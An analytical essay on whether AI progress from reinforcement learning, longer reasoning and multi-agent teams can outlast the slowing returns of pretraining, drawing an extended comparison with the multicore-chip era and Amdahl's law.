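Ord finds the same inference slope in other models and tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, also needed about 100 times the compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent on a practice version of AIME. Several families of OpenAI models needed about the same increase on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. But some models level off below 80 per cent on some tests, or improve more slowly.

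He has less evidence about RL. When OpenAI launched o3, the successor to o1, it showed a training curve for both models. The AIME score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points per increase, which is close to the first reading. OpenAI also compared the models at different reasoning lengths, and o3, with about ten times the RL compute, matched o1's scores using a third of the tokens. This fits the slopes, which imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to half a tenfold step in tokens, a factor of about 3.2.

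The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little evidence for Ord's rule, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute. GPT-5 also needed about a third of its predecessor's tokens on a test of programming and another of graduate-level science, which Ord notes would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. The models Ord compares may also differ in their pretraining. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov considers it very likely that o1 and o3 started from different pretrained models. If o3's was better, RL contributed even less to o3's lead over o1 than Ord assumes.

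### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

RL makes a model's reasoning more accurate at a given length and lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. In October 2025 Ord separated the two effects with Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had used the older model as the starting point for 3.7.

He drew a line relating the reasoning model's score to the number of tokens it used. The older model's score lay slightly below this line, and the vertical gap is the gain from RL at the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

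| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in the MATH set | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest an even split. They measured RL's contribution with the model's reasoning mode turned off, but acknowledged that its answers were still about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord's method corrects for this, but his table covers only one pair of models from one company, at an early stage of RL.

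The split also makes RL look less important than it was. Without RL, the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively, so the second column reflects both training and inference. Extra cores and parallel software depended on each other in the same way, so nobody could say how much of a speed-up came from each.

A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, raised a related objection. The commenter argued that every model's gains from inference compute eventually level off, and that training raises the level at which they do. The commenter asked whether xAI could have matched Grok 4 by letting the version without RL reason 100 times as long. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but his point was that the developer then has to pay for that reasoning, so RL does not avoid rising costs per query.

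How far RL extends the range of problems a model can solve is disputed. Nesov describes an experiment in which researchers gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models with RL did better when they had few attempts, but the models without it overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Additional training did not raise that number. On this evidence, RL made models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, but did not teach them to solve new ones.

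Such reliability is valuable because someone who gets 400 answers, one of them correct, still has to find the correct one, and for many tasks no program can do that. The experiment's training runs were also short, at 150 to 450 steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) takes the opposite view of commercial models, saying that RL lets them do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have let them do before.

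### RL compared with pretraining

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord needs to know how much inference compute has to grow to match a given increase in training compute. He relies on work by Andy Jones (2021) on programs that play board games and on an analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023). Both suggest that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold helps about as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold, or six tenfold increases, to match the 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between two GPT generations.

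| Resource | Increase worth one GPT generation | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 times | Once |
| Inference compute | 1,000 times | At every use |
| RL compute | 1,000,000 times | Once |

The last figure is the product of two rough estimates. Both sources for the exchange rate are older than reasoning models. With 16.5 points a step instead of 15, the figure of one million falls to about 280,000.

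Epoch AI advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt" because it depends on a few points from a chart whose details OpenAI has kept private. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the total cost. Better training methods can also make the RL curve steeper. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of the widely used GRPO. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the necessary increase in RL compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only how much the method matters.

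Ord connected the poor returns to how little a model learns from RL. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was correct. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation. A commenter in the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* pointed out that this can't explain the shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but stay just as steep. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as it went on.

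Ord accepted this, and the two worked out a better explanation. As training continues, the model writes longer attempts. For DeepSeek's R1, their length grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps $n$. Total compute $C$ is the number of steps times the length of each attempt, so it grows with $n^2$:

$$C \propto n^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant}.$$

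With 100 times the compute, the developer gets only ten times as many steps. If the model improves by the same amount for each tenfold increase in steps, then each tenfold increase in compute produces half the improvement it would if attempts stayed the same length.

RL would then need twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, whereas Ord's estimate implies three times as many. The commenter guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, in which case a gain equivalent to one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute. Developers could slow the decline by limiting the length of attempts, but much of the benefit in Ord's table came from long reasoning.

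By all these estimates, RL compute has a lower rate of return than pretraining compute. The estimates of how much lower differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody outside the companies has the data to narrow the range.

### The aggregate record

Overall progress has not slowed, even if reinforcement learning and inference compute yield much less improvement than pretraining did. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. By contrast, after the turn to multicore chips, performance growth on ordinary programs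 fell to less than half its earlier rate.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The horizons therefore show faster growth up to early 2026 but provide little evidence about the months since.

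The timing alone doesn't show that RL and inference compute caused the acceleration. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. That date is estimated from scattered scores and could easily be wrong by a few months, so it doesn't rule out RL and inference compute. But developers were also improving their training data and model designs and spending more on nearly everything, and in 2026 some apparently returned to larger pretrained models. The index can't separate these contributions.

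Ord's analysis implies fast progress at first. While RL was a tiny part of the budget, developers could repeatedly increase it tenfold at little cost, so even poor returns per step added up quickly. Ord predicts a slowdown only once RL costs about as much as pretraining. In early 2026 he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, though it might not show up on a benchmark that ignores cost. The steady rise to September 2026 is evidence against the view that progress had already stalled, but it doesn't yet test his forecast.

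The index also leaves out price. SPEC measured computers that people could buy at fairly ordinary prices, but an AI company can raise its benchmark score by letting the model reason for longer, whatever that costs. We therefore also have to look at prices to find out whether AI has avoided the slowdown that chip buyers experienced.

### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Ord illustrates the difference with the step from o1 to o3. If RL grew from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, total training compute rose by about 9 per cent, from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining. To get the same improvement through longer reasoning, OpenAI would have needed three times as many tokens, which would have tripled the cost of every answer.

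Which option is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. Let $R$ be what the developer has spent on RL, and $S$ what it will spend on running the model over its lifetime. Ten times the RL costs an additional $9R$, and three times the tokens cost an additional $2S$. If the two bring the same gain, more RL is cheaper as long as

$$9R < 2S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R < 0.22\,S.$$

If a model cost $100 million to pretrain and will cost $500 million to run, increasing RL spending tenfold from $1 million costs another $9 million, compared with $1 billion for the longer reasoning. A tenfold increase from $100 million costs another $900 million, which makes the two options about equal. The next tenfold increase costs another $9 billion. If the model were used ten times as much, one more tenfold increase in RL spending would be justified.

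Companies can charge more for better answers, but customers will only pay so much. In the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and that few would pay more than $10. If one GPT generation's worth of improvement takes 1,000 times the inference compute, higher prices can cover a tenfold increase, and the remaining hundredfold has to come from cheaper computing. Ord expects the cost of a given amount of inference to fall about threefold a year, so this would take about four years, compared with almost three between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On his figures, inference compute could still improve consumer products, but each generation after the first would take about six years because prices would already be near the most customers would pay.

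His critic replied that users will pay more for a model that can do longer and harder tasks because it is worth more to them. This is plausible for businesses, since a company that pays an engineer several hundred dollars a day has a much higher spending limit than someone with a $20 subscription. Ord allows that programming may be such a case.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the Redwood Research analyst Greenblatt (2026) argues that much of the concern about rising costs confuses the two. A larger task takes more work whoever does it. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and an AI agent does a one-hour task for $5. If a newer agent does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5 per cent of the engineer's, and progress of this kind can continue. If the newer agent needs $500, its cost has risen to half the engineer's,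 and another such increase would make it more expensive than the engineer.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction without testing it. A test would compare the growth rates of agents' running costs and time horizons. A summary of Ord's work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* says that agents' costs "may be growing even faster" than the length of the tasks they can do.

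The available data can't settle the matter. METR has charted how agents' time horizons rise with spending. Ord observes that every agent's curve eventually flattens, whereas a person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. But Greenblatt objected, and Ord accepted, that the chart shows what an agent had achieved when METR cut it off at a given cost, not the best result it could have produced on that budget. An agent that finishes just before its budget runs out would look useless if it were judged at half the cost.

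The price of a fixed level of ability has meanwhile fallen quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the general trend at a five- to tenfold fall each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

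Epoch AI names several causes, including cheaper hardware, shorter reasoning, and small models trained on the outputs of large ones. It also warns that benchmarks may overstate how capable these small models are, since they tend to be brittle, and that a model can't keep shrinking indefinitely and still be a capable agent.

Users who wait get today's best results at a much lower price, though always using the best model may cost more each year. After 2005, by contrast, owners of single-threaded programs gained little by waiting another year.

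### How long the new axes can last

RL could grow with little effect on total training compute until it used about as much compute as pretraining, and that period has ended or is about to end. A chart in xAI's launch video suggests that Grok 4 had reached that level by July 2025. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Once RL and pretraining each use one unit of compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold, and each further tenfold increase raises it nearly tenfold. Ord estimates that RL had grown about a millionfold by the time it matched pretraining, while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity, so he expects at most a jump or two more.

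That conclusion depends on the slope he used. If better methods have doubled it, as Epoch AI thinks possible, RL compute would need to grow 1,000-fold to match the gain from a GPT generation, which is still expensive but no longer absurd. Developers may also keep spending on RL, whatever the average return, for skills that models can't learn from pretraining. One contributor to the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* thought that RL could take 70 per cent of training compute for this reason, especially since text for pretraining is running out and RL can generate its own practice material.

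Long reasoning is also limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that is a million tokens. A model that reasons for longer has to replace its earlier work with a summary. Ord expects gains from additional reasoning to slow somewhat at that point, but the usual charts stop before they would show this. Using several agents in parallel doesn't avoid the problem, since they also have to read summaries of each other's work.

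Besides these separate limits, pretraining, RL and inference share one supply of chips, electricity and money. Moving compute from one to another can improve the return, but it doesn't increase the total. Multicore chips had the same weakness, because the additional cores shared the heat budget that had limited the single core.

Electricity is the closest counterpart to that heat budget. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the largest training systems' compute at 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. The energy efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs grew about 1.8-fold a year from 2012 to 2024. If both rates continued, the largest systems would need about twice as much power each year. Starting from one gigawatt in 2026, they would need about 15 gigawatts by 2030, the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. Power needs could grow faster once chip designers can no longer improve efficiency by using less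 precise numbers.

Nesov expects money to run short first. By his estimates, a leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that rate one would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not unless AI has transformed the economy by then. When spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve for the same money, about 1.4-fold a year. The largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028:

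$$3.55^{6} \approx 2{,}000 \approx 1.4^{22.6}.$$

The next 2,000-fold increase would therefore take more than 22 years, which is how Nesov arrives at a date of about 2050.

Other contributors to the discussion accept that growth will slow but question the rate. One expects chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Nvidia's profit margins could also shrink, which would make systems cheaper, but Nesov calculates that this would shorten the period by less than three years. Another contributor points out that progress lags behind compute because developers need time to learn how to use new machines. If compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

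Nesov's condition is that AI does not earn enough to pay for the larger systems. Whether it will be met is still unclear, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still rapidly increasing their spending on compute in 2026. RL and inference compute affect the outcome directly, because companies can keep building only if customers value what that compute produces.

Researchers forecast a limit to multicore scaling in 2011, six years after the first dual-core desktop processors. Ord published a similar forecast for RL about a year after o1. Chipmakers could double the number of cores only about once every two years, which allowed three doublings before the 2011 forecast. AI developers could multiply RL compute by ten within months because it started from almost nothing and they had so much other compute to divert to it. Starting that small made quick gains possible, but it also meant that the room for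 such large increases would soon run out.

The chip industry partly escaped the limit forecast in 2011 through GPUs and other specialised circuits, which were already on sale then. Ord explicitly allows for a new way of scaling, or a breakthrough that rescues an old one. Any AI equivalent of those circuits is probably also in use somewhere already, on a scale too small to show up in the trends.

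## Whether the new gains reach all tasks

After 2005, extra cores sped up only programs that could divide their work, and Thompson's study found that the benefit to firms depended on the software they already ran. The AI equivalent would be a division between tasks that gain from RL and inference compute and tasks that don't. People usually separate the two by whether a program can check the answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that gains also extend to tasks whose answers a program can't check, though unevenly, and that other features of a task matter too.

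### Tasks that a program can check

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls automatic checks a powerful source of rewards for RL in fields such as mathematics and programming, but says they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For subjective tasks, developers use a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer.

If gains were limited to tasks whose answers are checked during training, RL on mathematics would improve only mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy with RL on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems.

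| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that learned by imitation got worse at everything else in the table except science. An audit of more than 20 published models found a similar contrast between the two methods. The gains from RL were still uneven, at 15 points in science, 11 in programming and less than 1 in following instructions. The CoQA result is hard to interpret because the starting score of 10 suggests the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form.

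In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on checkable rewards with training on a reward model, using a smaller Qwen3 model and 5,000 prompts per run. One run used mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. The other used open-ended chat prompts and a reward model that had no access to correct answers. Both runs raised the score on a standard mathematics test from about 72 to about 80, and on a programming test from 58.5 to more than 82.

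In open-ended conversation the two runs differed widely. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges which of two replies is better, the win rate rose from 4 per cent to 30 after training on mathematics and to 61 after training on chat. Training on mathematics therefore produced about 45 per cent of the improvement that training on chat did, and about 71 per cent on a second test of the same kind. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still won only about 30 per cent of the time.

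This division between AI tasks is less strict than the one in chips, where a single-threaded program gained nothing from a second core. Developers can also train directly on tasks that no program can check. But the models in these experiments were small, and language models both gave the rewards for chat and judged the results, so the rewards and the evaluation may favor the same kinds of replies. Chat is also an easy kind of uncheckable task, because a reader can tell within a minute whether a reply is helpful. Neither experiment tested work that takes much longer to judge, such as a plan for a Mars mission.

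### Tasks the model can already sometimes solve

Training the model on chat improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. The chat prompts probably taught it little mathematics, so it must already have had much of that ability after pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is true of RL in general. Their experiments show the pattern Nesov described, in which models without RL overtake models with it given enough attempts at each problem. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems without RL than with it, given 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the solutions to the 25 hardest problems that a model without RL had solved in another set, and found at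 least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

RL depends on occasional success because it can only reinforce what the model happens to do. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 47 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.6 per cent. When every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, so training cannot reinforce one over another.

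Other experiments do find new abilities after RL, mostly new combinations of old skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) attributes the difference between the two sets of results to what the model could do before RL. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, RL makes them more frequent. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. Qu tested this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some versions had mastered every component but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for RL to start working.

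Papers disagree about how much help RL needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught models to solve problems with three to five linked parts only if they had first seen two-part examples. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that mastering the separate skills was enough. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which compared models from three families, reports that training those skills with RL one at a time doesn't teach a model to combine them well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised success even with 256 attempts. It gave the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability, so some of the new reasoning came from the teacher.

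A task can therefore be perfectly checkable and still gain nothing from RL if the pretrained model lacks a skill the task requires. This also makes RL more dependent on pretraining than core count was on clock speed. If pretraining stopped adding skills, RL would eventually have fewer left to strengthen and combine. The experiments can't show how soon that would happen, because they used small models and far less RL than commercial developers use.

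### Tasks that several agents can share

Using several agents at once is the part of AI scaling most like adding cores. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total compute budget as the single agent.

On financial research, teams in which one agent directed the others did best, raising the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, while teams succeeded between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent of the time. Teams made almost no difference on average across the six benchmarks. They generally lowered the success rate where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, but this threshold is only a rough guide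 because the formula behind it explained 37 per cent of the variation in results.

Amdahl's law accounts for much of the contrast. In one example from the finance benchmark, a single agent researching a merger spent seven turns on searches, one after another. The team gave regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations to three agents, and a fourth combined their findings. Suppose that the seven turns divide evenly among three agents, and that combining the findings takes one more turn, which doesn't divide. The parallel share is then seven-eighths, and the speed-up is

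$$S(3) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7/8}{3}} = 2.4.$$

More agents could raise the speed-up to at most 8. If handing out the work takes another turn, the speed-up with three agents falls to about 1.8. In Minecraft, an agent had to look up a recipe, move the materials and then craft the object. Each step depends on the one before, so none of the work can be done in parallel and extra agents can't speed it up.

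Kim and colleagues measured success, not time, so the calculation shows only how far each job can be divided. It also doesn't explain why the Minecraft teams did worse than a single agent, since Amdahl's law predicts no change for them. Idle cores don't slow down a busy one, but agents that share a budget use some of it for messages to each other. For the same performance, the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Lin and colleagues, who compared long reasoning to Turbo Boost, adapt Amdahl's formula by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency factor. If that factor is one-half, the speed-up in the finance example falls from 2.4 to 1.4. Even their version predicts no loss for wholly sequential work.

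*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how long teams of up to five agents took to complete 20 programming subtasks, of which 18, 10 or 4 were independent. For five agents, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and teams gained almost nothing on the mostly sequential work. On the most parallel work, teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, even though the researchers had assigned the subtasks in advance.

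Newer models gain little from working in teams of agents on large programming jobs. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had three generations of OpenAI's Sol models, GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1, build whole programs. Letting the main agent delegate to others raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it didn't come from dividing the work. On one task, a single GPT-5.6 agent passed 47 per cent of the tests and a team passed 77. The single agent passed 75 per cent when the researchers told it, in effect, to study the original program carefully before starting. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and a team added only 2 points.

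How the agents divide the work matters as much as how many there are. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) required agents to delegate parts of the job of making a model run more efficiently. This raised the income that Claude Opus 5.5's system would earn from $7.31 to $10.32 per GPU-hour, but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the whole engine, but when it had to delegate, it handed out only small fixes. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that generic teams did worse than one agent on two programming benchmarks, while a more selective method did best on research tasks. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, splitting work only when the time saved exceeds the coordination overhead, and finished jobs 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code on average.

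Teams of agents may still matter for very long jobs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites an argument that, for the same number of tokens, one agent uses information better than several that exchange summaries. But it also cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a fresh agent. Those steps ran in sequence, so the benefit came from keeping each agent's job short.

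### Serial work on parallel chips

Chipmakers stopped trying to make serial work faster and instead sold chips that could do more work in parallel. Reasoning models reverse this shift by running long serial chains of steps on hardware built for parallel work.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* explains why the chains might be necessary. Extra solvers can help with an easy Sudoku, where many blanks can be filled in independently, but not with a hard one, where each blank depends on others. The paper calls a problem parallel if a network of reasonable size can solve it in a number of consecutive steps that grows far more slowly than the size of the input, roughly as a power of that size's logarithm. Adding up 1,000 numbers is parallel, because adding them in pairs takes ten rounds instead of 999 steps. Predicting where many colliding balls will end up is probably serial, since each collision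 changes the next.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it produces each token in a fixed number of consecutive steps, however hard the problem is. Written reasoning removes that limit because each new token starts another pass through the network, and that pass can use the results of earlier ones. In mathematics experiments the paper cites, one long chain consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

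The paper acknowledges that the hypothesis has limits. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps can't be made parallel. The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Many cases in practice may be easier to divide, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

Generating a long chain of tokens uses today's chips inefficiently. Suppose a model fills 70 gigabytes of memory and a GPU can read 3.5 terabytes a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Each token requires reading every parameter once, which takes 20 milliseconds, so the model writes at most 50 tokens a second, and a chain of 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. The operator can keep them busy by serving many users at once, but this doesn't speed up any individual answer. Spreading the model over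 several GPUs does, until communication between them becomes the bottleneck. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which studies models that must process their input step by step, describes such work as close to the worst case for current hardware.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* therefore calls for chips with higher clock speeds and less delay in moving data. Given the history of clock speed, reducing the delay is the better prospect. Jobs with long chains of dependent steps, which multicore chips helped least, are among those that reasoning models have improved most. Unlike a faster core, which gave the same answer sooner, a longer chain of reasoning improves the answer but takes more time.

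### Work that changes to suit the machine

All these divisions assume that the task is fixed. Gustafson objected to the same assumption in Amdahl's law because researchers with larger machines run larger problems. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) extends Gustafson's argument to AI. It replaces the parallel share of a job with the "value-scalable fraction", the share for which more compute keeps improving the result.

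The share of a task that can run in parallel can differ from the share that is value-scalable, meaning that more compute makes its result more valuable. Drawing a video-game scene at a fixed resolution is highly parallel, but more compute adds little once the picture is complete. A ray-traced picture keeps improving with more compute. Graphics programmers now often trace only a few paths of light and use a neural network to clean up the noisy image, so the network becomes the part worth enlarging. Lu expects work in many fields to shift similarly towards stages that benefit from more compute. Circuits built for one narrow stage would then be harder to justify. In Lu's model, if 90 per cent of the work is value-scalable, such circuits are worth building only if they are more than ten times as efficient as programmable ones.

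The list of tasks that gain today may grow, because some tasks that lack a check can be given one. A company that wants software rebuilt, for example, can supply the old version, and the model can then compare the two on any input. Lyu and colleagues found that the gain from using teams of agents was concentrated on hard tasks when the agents had such a program to compare with, but not when they had only a written description. The lack of a check is one possible explanation for the difference.

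But Lu offers a conceptual model and examples, not measurements. The value-scalable fraction is by definition the part that benefits from compute, so no one can use it to predict which tasks will benefit. Changing a task to suit the machine can also change what the customer gets. A school could replace essays with multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, but it would no longer be teaching the same thing.

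### Who has to adapt

Programmers had to do most of the adapting to multicore chips, rewriting their software before its users gained anything. AI users often get the improvement without changing anything, because the new model accepts the same requests as the old one. The model's developer does much of the work instead. In *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to operate computer programs through their windows and buttons, each RL task needs a written instruction, a software setup, and a check that fails at the start and passes once the job is done. Creating these by hand is expensive, so the developers automated the process and then had to test whether the checks matched the instructions.

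To get the largest gains, users may still need to write tests, give the model access to their files and tools, and pay for longer runs. Lyu and colleagues spent under $20 on a typical run that ended when the agent treated the job as finished, but about $500 on one in which a team of GPT-5.6 agents worked for many hours. Users of commercial tools can start such a team with a one-sentence request, and they pay for it even if the program doesn't improve.

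The need for human judgement can also limit how much AI agents speed up a project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula by treating agents as the processors and decisions that need human judgement as the share of work that can't run in parallel. If those decisions take up a tenth of a project, agents can finish it at most ten times as fast. The paper's simulations illustrate the assumption that these decisions can't run in parallel, but don't test it. Their share of the work will also fall if models learn to make more of them. As Gustafson's argument suggests, a person could also use agents to take on more routine work rather than finish one project sooner.

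Users may only have to do some of the adapting for a short time. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, users had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to check thoroughly, while GPT-6.1 Sol did more of this checking unprompted.
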